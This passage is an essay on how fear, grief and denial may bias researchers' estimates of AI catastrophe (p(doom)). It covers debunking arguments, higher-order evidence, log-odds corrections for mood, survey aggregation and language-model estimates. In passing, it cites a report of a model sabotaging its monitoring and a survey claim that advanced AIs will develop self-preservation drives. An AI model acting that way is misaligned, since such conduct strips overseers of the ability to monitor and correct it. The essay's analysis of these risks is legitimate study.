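On this account, the belief produces the mood. The gloom of the late nineteenth century was no reason to doubt the physics that had caused it. A mood can still mislead people who absorb it without examining the reasons behind it. A student who has heard since childhood that humanity is finished may give a high p(doom) because it sounds normal, but the same mood is no reason to doubt a colleague's estimate if she based it on test results.

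Dread can also motivate people to find evidence that ends it. In *Existential Risks in an Age of Science*, nescio13 (2026) recalls that eighteenth-century scientists worried that the solar system was unstable. Their work on the problem advanced mathematics and astronomy, and showed that it was more stable than they had hoped. nescio13 doubts that any such discovery could end the dread of AI, partly because AI systems may soon build their successors too quickly for people to spot a threat in time. If so, people may remain afraid because nothing could settle the question, rather than because they ignore evidence.

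Other critics attribute some warnings to self-interest. Andrew Ng, founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, argues in The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom* that some companies spread fear to burden competitors with regulation or to attract investors. He adds that people who get attention for mild warnings may make stronger ones, and then feel obliged to stay consistent. Tenbarge (2026), in *I don't believe AI will kill us all*, also blames a campaign by billionaires to profit from panic. Ng concedes that individual motives are hard to guess, so he usually argues about the effects of policies instead.

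Velcro City's *the cozy catastrophists of cosplay doomerism* accuses AI pessimists of "performing a fear they don’t really feel". A critic can't consistently accuse someone of this and also claim that fear inflates that person's estimate, because fear can't have raised the p(doom) of someone who isn't afraid.

### What a debunking argument has to show

Rejecting a claim merely because of where someone got it is the genetic fallacy. A researcher who first worried about AI after a nightmare may be right about AI. As one of Valentine's readers pointed out, people can be terrified of a catastrophe that is really coming.

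Finding the cause of a belief isn't enough to discredit it. White's *You just believe that because* (2010) gives the example of believing that a friend's baby is a boy because you remember that its name is Owen. The memory causes the belief and is also a good reason for it. By contrast, Vavova's *Irrelevant Influences* (2018) discusses causes such as upbringing, which have no bearing on whether a belief is true. Philosophers disagree about when discovering such a cause should make someone change their mind.

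A sound debunking argument against a p(doom) needs two premises:

1. A feeling caused the estimate.
2. The feeling would have caused the same estimate whether or not AI was dangerous.

The table applies them to four researchers who all give 20%.

| How she reached 20% | Did a feeling cause it? | Would the feeling have had this effect if AI were safe? | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grief for her mother raised it from 10% | Yes, the increase | Yes | Discount the increase |
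| A report of a model sabotaging its monitoring frightened her | Partly | Less often, if safe models rarely do this | Judge the report |
| She worked it out, then became frightened | No | The question doesn't arise | Ignore the fear |
| Anxiety led her to study AI, and the arguments convinced her | Indirectly | Only if the anxiety made bad arguments convincing | Judge the arguments |

Even when both premises are true, they only justify disregarding the estimate. Suppose a listener's p(doom) is 5%, and a researcher he respects tells him that hers is very high. He thinks there is an 80% chance she would say this if a catastrophe were coming and a 20% chance if it were not, so hearing it multiplies his odds by four and raises his estimate to about 17%. If he then learns that an old dread would have made her say it either way, her opinion is no longer evidence, and he should return to 5%. He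 has no reason to go lower, because her dread is not evidence of safety.

Usually the listener will only suspect that dread is responsible for her high estimate. Suppose he thinks there is a 50% chance that it is, and that if so, she had an 80% chance of giving a high estimate whether or not a catastrophe is coming. If no catastrophe is coming, the probability that she gives a high estimate is then the average of 80% (if dread is responsible) and 20% (if it isn't), which is 50%. He should therefore multiply his odds of catastrophe by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, which brings his estimate to about 8%.

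### Evidence about one's own reliability

People can also apply psychological explanations to themselves. Christensen (2010), in *Higher-Order Evidence*, points out that a new weather forecast may give you a reason to change your mind about tomorrow's sunshine without suggesting that you reasoned badly before. Discovering that you are exhausted, by contrast, gives you a reason to distrust your thinking, even though it isn't evidence about the weather.

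In one example, a student solves a logic puzzle and then hears that someone put a drug in her coffee. People who take the drug solve such puzzles correctly only half the time and don't notice anything wrong. Even if the drug had no effect on her and her solution is perfect, she should become less sure of it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence*, some philosophers think that learning about an irrelevant influence, such as a religious upbringing, can give people the same kind of reason for doubt.

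A researcher who puts her p(doom) at 40% after a month of sleeping three hours a night should be less confident in that number until she has checked it when she is rested. Her exhaustion is not evidence about AI, and on its own it doesn't show whether 40% is too high or too low.

She might reread her argument, find it convincing, and conclude that exhaustion did no harm. That would be circular, because she would be using the reasoning in doubt to check that same reasoning. Christensen (2011) argues in *Disagreement, question-begging and epistemic self-criticism* that we should avoid this circularity when other people disagree with us by assessing their reliability independently of our own reasoning about the dispute. This rule is hard to state exactly, and he takes up that problem in *Formulating Independence*. One of his examples there is someone who draws a conclusion from statistics and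 then learns that he is bad at statistical thinking. Finding his own calculation convincing should not reassure him much.

Valentine similarly says that a compelling argument for doom can't show whether terror has distorted people's judgment. This is true if terror could make almost any bad argument compelling. But one of his readers replied that if the distortion is weaker, good evidence, such as experiments in which models misbehave, should still count for something. People who aren't frightened can examine those experiments too.

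The ban on circular reasoning also applies to critics. Someone who says that only fear could explain a p(doom) of 40%, because AI is obviously safe, has assumed that the estimate is wrong in order to diagnose the person who made it. One reader accused Valentine of something close to this. People on the forum call it Bulverism, which means assuming that someone is wrong and then explaining the error by their psychology. Valentine denied it and said he wanted to agree on signs that could show whether his explanation was right.

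A distortion could in principle be so complete that nobody affected could correct it. In an interview with 3:16 AM, Christensen considered a drug that gives people wildly inaccurate beliefs about everything, including how to avoid the drug's effects. Asking how someone with excellent evidence of having taken it should respond, he said, "It beats me." Valentine describes something close to this when he says there is "no obvious place outside the pain from which to observe it". But he also believes he noticed the problem in himself, so the distortion can't always be complete. A researcher who worries about such a distortion can ask calmer colleagues to assess her evidence without telling them her estimate.

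### The same test for denial

Those who accuse optimists of denial need the same two premises. They have to show that a wish to avoid a painful thought lowered the estimate, and that it would have done so even if AI were very dangerous. Yoshua Bengio remembers avoiding the thought of catastrophe, which supports the first premise. The second is only partly true of him. His avoidance may have delayed his response to the evidence, but he changed his mind within months of ChatGPT's release.

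Most optimists have made no such admission. When Jensen Huang calls talk of extinction "complete nonsense", we learn that he rejects the idea, but not which feelings, if any, contributed to his view. A critic can always invent a feeling to explain an estimate, such as dread for a high p(doom), denial for a low one, or a wish to seem reasonable for anything in between. Because a critic can do this for any estimate, the fact that such an explanation is available is not evidence that the person is biased.

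Debunking only one side can change a listener's estimate greatly. Suppose he starts at 10% and hears from two equally well-informed researchers who reached their views independently. The pessimist's opinion would multiply his odds by four, and the optimist's would divide them by four. If he decides that a feeling fully explains one of these opinions, he counts only the other.

| Whose opinion the listener discounts | His resulting p(doom) |
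|---|---|
| Neither | 10% |
| Both | 10% |
| Only the pessimist's, as dread | 2.7% |
| Only the optimist's, as denial | 31% |

The two charges cancel here because the opinions are equally strong and the listener treats them alike. He would be right to discount one more than the other if he had better evidence that it was biased, such as the pessimist saying that her estimate doubles whenever she is ill, but his dislike of her conclusion is not such evidence. *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)* (Ballantyne, 2015) extends the question of bias to the accuser, and a listener who finds only his opponents emotional should suspect that he has looked harder for their biases than for his own.

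Cancelling the charges removes only the weight of the two researchers' opinions. If either of them also presents an experiment showing how well people can control a model, the listener should judge the experiment by its methods and results, which may move his estimate far from 10%.

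## How to adjust an estimate for its author's emotional state

If grief has raised a researcher's p(doom), a listener should subtract the increase, so he needs some idea of how large it is. The subtraction is easiest in log-odds, where separate influences on a belief add up:

reported log-odds = log-odds the evidence supports + mood effect + noise

The first term on the right is the answer she would give on the same evidence in a neutral mood. The mood effect is positive if her feelings raise the estimate and negative if they lower it. Noise is anything else that makes her answer vary between occasions, such as rounding or which example came to mind first.

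Nobody has measured the mood effect for p(doom), so the listener has to guess it from research on other judgments. Those studies often report a standardised effect, which is the difference a mood makes divided by the standard deviation between people. Multiplying it by the spread of p(doom)s between people, in log-odds, gives a shift he can use:

1. Convert the reported probability p to odds, p/(1 − p).
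2. Multiply the standardised effect by the spread to get the shift.
3. Divide the odds by e raised to the power of the shift. If the feeling lowered the estimate, multiply instead.
4. Convert the new odds back to a probability, odds/(1 + odds).

Suppose the researcher reports 20%, and the listener assumes an effect of 0.2 and a spread of 1.5. The shift is 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3, and e^0.3 is about 1.35. Her odds of 0.25 become 0.25/1.35 = 0.185, or a probability of about 16%. If a colleague in the same mood reports 90%, the same correction gives about 87%.

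### Where the inputs come from

Both inputs are assumptions. An effect of 0.2 matches the average in Krizan and Windschitl's experiments on wishful thinking about realistic events, and a shift of 0.3 is close to the 0.34 that Johnson and Tversky's sad stories produced. The effect on p(doom) could be larger or smaller.

The spread depends on the group. In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit on existential risk gave their probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, and the middle half of their answers ran from 14% to 50%. If their log-odds follow a bell curve, the standard deviation is about 1.3. AI researchers disagree more among themselves. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of answers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey ran from 0% to 70%. Under the same assumption, the distance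 from the median of 5% to 70% implies a standard deviation of about 2.3. The lower half gives no usable figure because an answer of 0% has no finite log-odds.

The table shows how much the choice of inputs matters.

| Effect | Spread | Shift | 5% becomes | 20% becomes | 90% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 4.5% | 18% | 89% |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.30 | 3.8% | 16% | 87% |
| 0.2 | 2.3 | 0.46 | 3.2% | 14% | 85% |
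| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 2.4% | 11% | 81% |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 1.15 | 1.6% | 7% | 74% |

Even the adjustment in the last row of the table leaves a high estimate high. To bring 90% down to 5%, a listener would have to divide the odds by 171, a shift of 5.1 in log-odds. With a spread of 2.3, that requires a standardised effect of 2.2, enough to move someone from the middle of the group past almost 99% of its members. No experiment on mood and risk judgment has found an effect close to that size. A critic who thinks someone's 90% should be 5% therefore has to find fault with the reasons for it.

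The formula also helps prevent overcorrection. For example, lowering an estimate from 20% to 2% to correct for its author's depression divides the odds by about 12, a shift of 2.5 in log-odds. That is about eight times the correction in the worked case and more than twice the largest correction in the table.

A reader should subtract the full effect of an author's feelings from an estimate only if those feelings carry no information about AI. If an engineer is afraid because of something she saw a model do, the reader should subtract only what her fear added beyond that evidence, and will rarely know how much that was.

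### When the mood is unknown

Most p(doom)s are published without any account of how their authors felt. Suppose 30% of researchers are distressed and distress adds 0.3 to their log-odds. The average correction is then to subtract 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 from the log-odds, which lowers a 20% estimate to 18.6%. It is more honest to report a range, from 16% if the author was distressed to 20% if she was in a normal mood.

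A high estimate is weak evidence that its author is distressed, though people tend to overrate this evidence. Suppose a researcher's p(doom) is about 50%, which is two standard deviations above a median of 5% when the spread is 1.5. If distress has an effect of 0.2, distressed people are about 1.5 times as likely as others to give an answer that high. The chance that she is distressed therefore rises only from 30% to about 38%. Concluding from her answer that she must be in despair assumes a far stronger link than the research supports.

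Denial complicates the correction because it biases estimates in the opposite direction from fear. If avoiding a painful thought lowers an optimist's log-odds by 0.3, his 5% should become about 6.6%. The same person can be both frightened and in denial, and two effects of equal size would cancel. A listener who can't tell which way an author's feelings bias an estimate should leave the middle roughly where it was and widen the range in both directions, so that 20% becomes "somewhere from 16% to 25%". Always correcting downwards is justified only if he has evidence that distress is more common or more powerful than denial among the people he is listening to.

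### When a whole group shares a mood

Averaging many people's answers cancels out their individual moods but not a mood they share. If respondents' log-odds have a standard deviation of 1.5, the average of 1,321 independent answers would have a standard error of only 0.04. But if a war or a month of frightening news had raised everyone's log-odds by 0.3, the average would still be 0.3 too high, and a true median of 3.8% would appear as 5% however many people took part.

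Moods that are only partly shared can also cause this problem. If the errors of n people have an average pairwise correlation of r, the survey gives only as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent answers. With 1,321 people and a correlation of 0.04, that is about 25.

The median protects against a few people with extreme feelings. Suppose the median among calm respondents is 5% and their mean is 10%, and panic makes a tenth of the sample answer 99%. The mean jumps to about 19%, but the median rises only to about 6%. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in the journal version of the AI Impacts survey, note that averages of many noisy predictions can be fairly accurate in other fields, but warn that even the average is unreliable if small changes in wording move a whole group's answers. A mood shared by the whole group poses the same problem.

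People who meet often and read the same things are the most likely to share a mood. The summit attendees' median was 25%. One critic complained that the organisers had invited people partly for their views and given them influential memos to read before polling them. An organiser replied that many had probably answered before reading the memos. The gap between the attendees' 25% and the AI researchers' 5% is 1.8 in log-odds. If a shared mood raised the attendees' estimates by 0.3 in log-odds, it would explain about a sixth of that gap.

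Comparing AI experts with superforecasters, who do not work under a laboratory's deadlines, can help. Grace and colleagues cite figures from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which AI experts gave a median of 3% for extinction caused by AI by 2100 and superforecasters gave 0.38%. The gap is 2.1 in log-odds, seven times the shift in the worked case. The two groups also differ in what they know and how they reason, so the comparison can limit how much of the gap a mood could plausibly explain, but it can't measure the mood.

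### Checks that need no guess about feelings

A reader can often learn more by examining an author's premises than by adjusting for her mood. Of the 111 experts in Field's survey, 35% agreed that we can always turn off AIs that behave badly, and 51% agreed that advanced AIs will spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation. Researchers can investigate both claims with experiments whose results don't depend on anyone's emotional state.

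But debating the premises doesn't guarantee agreement. During the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters exchanged arguments for four months with a financial incentive to persuade each other. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views. Reviewing the arguments probably helps most when a person hasn't heard them yet, as with the newcomers at the Harvard event that Kestin and Soares studied.

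Someone who answers from a bad feeling about AI should also see little chance of a wonderful future. Yet among the researchers in Grace and colleagues' survey who thought bad outcomes more likely than good ones, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good outcome, such as rapid growth in human flourishing. This is evidence that their answers don't simply reflect a feeling of doom, but it is mild because 5% is a low threshold.

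The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* notes that tournament participants who gave higher estimates of AI risk also tended to give higher estimates for biological and nuclear catastrophes. General gloom would produce this pattern, but so would a considered belief that civilisation is fragile. One reader suggested giving participants a personality test, expecting that those concerned about AI would score higher on neuroticism.

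#### Conditional probabilities

Asking for conditional probabilities can expose an estimate that doesn't fit the author's own beliefs. Joe Carlsmith's *predictable updating about ai risk* (2023) gives an example about GPT-6, then a distant prospect. Suppose someone thinks GPT-6 has an 80% chance of being "scary smart", and puts the chance of doom at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Her p(doom) should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. If she says 10% when asked directly, at least one of her numbers must be wrong.

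Carlsmith found a similar problem in his own report on AI risk. He had put the chance of doom by 2070 at 5% and the chance that people would build the relevant kind of AI by then at 65%. Together these implied that he would consider humanity about 92% safe once such systems existed. He expected to be much more frightened than that when he faced machines better than humans at science, strategy and persuasion, so he concluded that 5% was too low.

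His correction relies partly on a feeling he expected to have, so it is not free of emotion. The figures of 5% and 65% imply about 8%, but the arithmetic can't show whether 8% is too low. Someone who dislikes the implied number should look for a reason that would also convince a calm person.

Conditional questions can also identify factors that affect an estimate more than mood does. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts for the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median was 2% if AI progress is slow until 2030 and 10% if it is rapid. That difference is 1.7 in log-odds, more than five times the shift in the worked case. Two forecasters who disagree about p(doom) should therefore compare their views on the speed of AI progress before their moods.

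#### One person's estimates over months

A record of someone's estimates can reveal moods because real evidence rarely moves an estimate back and forth for long. One of Carlsmith's readers worked out a limit on how likely such swings are. A person who reasons consistently must expect her future estimate to equal her present one on average. If she is at 20%, she can give at most a 2/3 chance of later reaching 30%, since 2/3 × 30% is already 20%. From 30%, the chance of returning to 20% is at most 7/8, because her probability of survival would have to rise from 70% to 80%, and 70/80 is 7/8. The probability of ten round trips in a row should therefore be at most (2/3 × 7/8)^10, or about 0.5%.

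The limit is looser for smaller swings. A mood that shifts an estimate by 0.3 in log-odds would move it between 20% and about 25%, and the probability that news alone would cause ten of those round trips could be as high as about 6%. If a researcher's estimate rises every Monday and falls every Friday for ten weeks, her working week explains the pattern better than the news does.

Stable estimates are weaker evidence, because people remember and repeat their answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares two forecasts, made nine months apart by the same panel, of how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040. The panel used a ten-level scale on which credit cards rank seventh and electricity eighth. About 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first forecast, while 15% raised it by more than one level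 and 11% lowered it by more than one. The average rose by 0.20 among experts and by 0.39 among superforecasters, who had started lower. When groups with different jobs move towards the same answer, shared evidence is a more natural explanation than a shared mood. But the question was about the size of AI's impact, which could be good, so the answers are weak evidence about fear.

### Are language models a mood-free comparison?

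A machine cannot lose its mother or worry about its children, so its estimate might seem to show what the evidence supports, unaffected by mood. In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 large language models from 33 developers AI Impacts' plainest question about extinction, five times each. Their median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. The standard deviation was 4.6 percentage points, compared with 23 among the human researchers.

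Kauk thinks the models probably did not reach such similar answers independently. Developers train them on human writing, which includes the published surveys, and 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. If worried people produce most of the writing about AI extinction, their fear could raise the models' answers. Companies also adjust how their models respond to sensitive questions, which could raise or lower the answers. Agreement among 241 models may therefore be little stronger as evidence than one opinion.

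Using the models as a neutral standard also leads to contradictory conclusions. The models' 10% is higher than the researchers' median of 5%, which would suggest that researchers are in denial, but lower than the researchers' mean of 16.2%, which would suggest that they are too frightened. Neither conclusion follows unless the models' answer is right, and nobody can check that.

Some of Kauk's other results are harder to explain as a plain average of human opinion. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, rising from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. Newer models' estimates were closer together but not higher. Longer reasoning barely changed the models' best guesses, though it raised the upper end of their plausible ranges. These results could mean that stronger models understand the danger better, or only that they reproduce the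 published estimates differently. Kauk suggests testing whether the answers persist when developers withhold published estimates from training. An experimenter could also insert a sad newspaper story before the question to test whether text that saddens people raises a model's estimate too.

The study shows that an estimate can be noisy even when no mood affects it. Nearly half of the variation between single answers came from repeating the same question to the same model at the same setting. Averaging five answers made the results much more reliable, and people can use that technique too.

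### What forecasters can do for themselves

The simplest precaution is to name the mood and its likely cause before giving a number. A forecaster might write "slept four hours, father in hospital" beside her estimate. Schwarz and Clore's experiments suggest that this weakens a bad mood's influence, although later studies found smaller mood effects.

Knowing that a bleak outlook comes from a mood doesn't always make it go away. In *shite world day*, Katja Grace, who led the AI Impacts surveys, describes a low mood in which the world seemed small and surreal. She could tell that this was "a me thing", because everything had looked different two days earlier and the world rarely changes radically in two days. She still found this hard to believe, and she thinks it is harder after two months than after two days. A written record would help most in those longer spells, when the forecaster can't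 easily remember how the future looked before. One of Grace's readers rightly warned that despair can be a personal inclination and also be justified by events.

The forecaster can next re-estimate on another day, but a few repeats can't measure a small mood effect. Suppose her answers vary randomly with a standard deviation of 0.5 in log-odds, so that if her settled view is 20%, she usually says something between 13% and 29%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a mood effect of 0.3 in log-odds, she would need about 44 pairs of estimates, each with one from a good day and one from a bad day. Fewer than ten pairs would be enough to detect an effect three times as large. She should write exact numbers, because the wide answer ranges that Kestin and Soares used would hide a change from 50% to 43%.

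She can also measure how her mood affects her guesses on questions with known answers. On each occasion, she could guess the yearly deaths from ten causes, as Johnson and Tversky's participants did, using new causes each time and looking up the figures only at the end. If her guesses are 40% higher relative to the true figures on bad days than on good days, her personal shift is about 0.34. This shift may not carry over to extinction, but it comes from her own guesses rather than an average across students.

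Forecasters can use two exercises to test whether an estimate rests on reasons. Heninger suggests randomly choosing a gloomy or hopeful answer to each of his nine questions about AI, such as how soon it will arrive and how hard it is to control, and then trying to describe a plausible future that fits the mixture. If only the uniformly gloomy future feels real to the forecaster, she may be answering from a mood. The second exercise is to restate the estimate in a different form. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement remarked that a 0.1% chance of extinction sounds low while one in a thousand sounds high, although they are equal. A forecaster who accepts one and rejects the other has not yet settled on a probability.

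Nate Soares, who gave the Harvard talk, advises people to stop matching their mood to the state of the world. He compares grimness to a gauge with perhaps a dozen settings, far too few to register the troubles of billions of people. He thinks it should respond to the work at hand, rising when a task is hard and falling when there is time to rest. A person can believe that humanity is in great danger and still enjoy a picnic. Soares offers this as advice for living and working, without experimental evidence, and at least one reader who tried it could not change his mood at will. If it worked, it would also help forecasters, because someone whose mood depends on the day's tasks has no reason to raise her p(doom) when she feels bad or to suspect herself of complacency when she feels good.

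Carlsmith advises asking now how future events would change the estimate. The chance that a probability will ever grow x-fold should be at most 1 in x, so someone whose estimate is 1% should see at most a 10% chance that it will ever reach 10%. If she thinks there is a 50% chance that a new model will appear next year and frighten her into saying 10%, either her 1% is already too low or she expects to overreact.

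To decide which, she can ask whether the new model would tell her anything she does not already expect. Carlsmith usually trusts his later self, who will have seen more. He had expected AI to improve quickly but was repeatedly startled when it did, and he concluded that his feelings had not reflected what he knew. He makes an exception for someone with a phobia of flying, who knows that a crash will seem more likely once she is on the plane and should not raise her estimate in advance. Similarly, a despairing researcher who puts doom at 99.99% should see less than a 1% chance that anything will ever bring her down to 99%. If she can easily imagine an experiment that would, she is less certain than she says.
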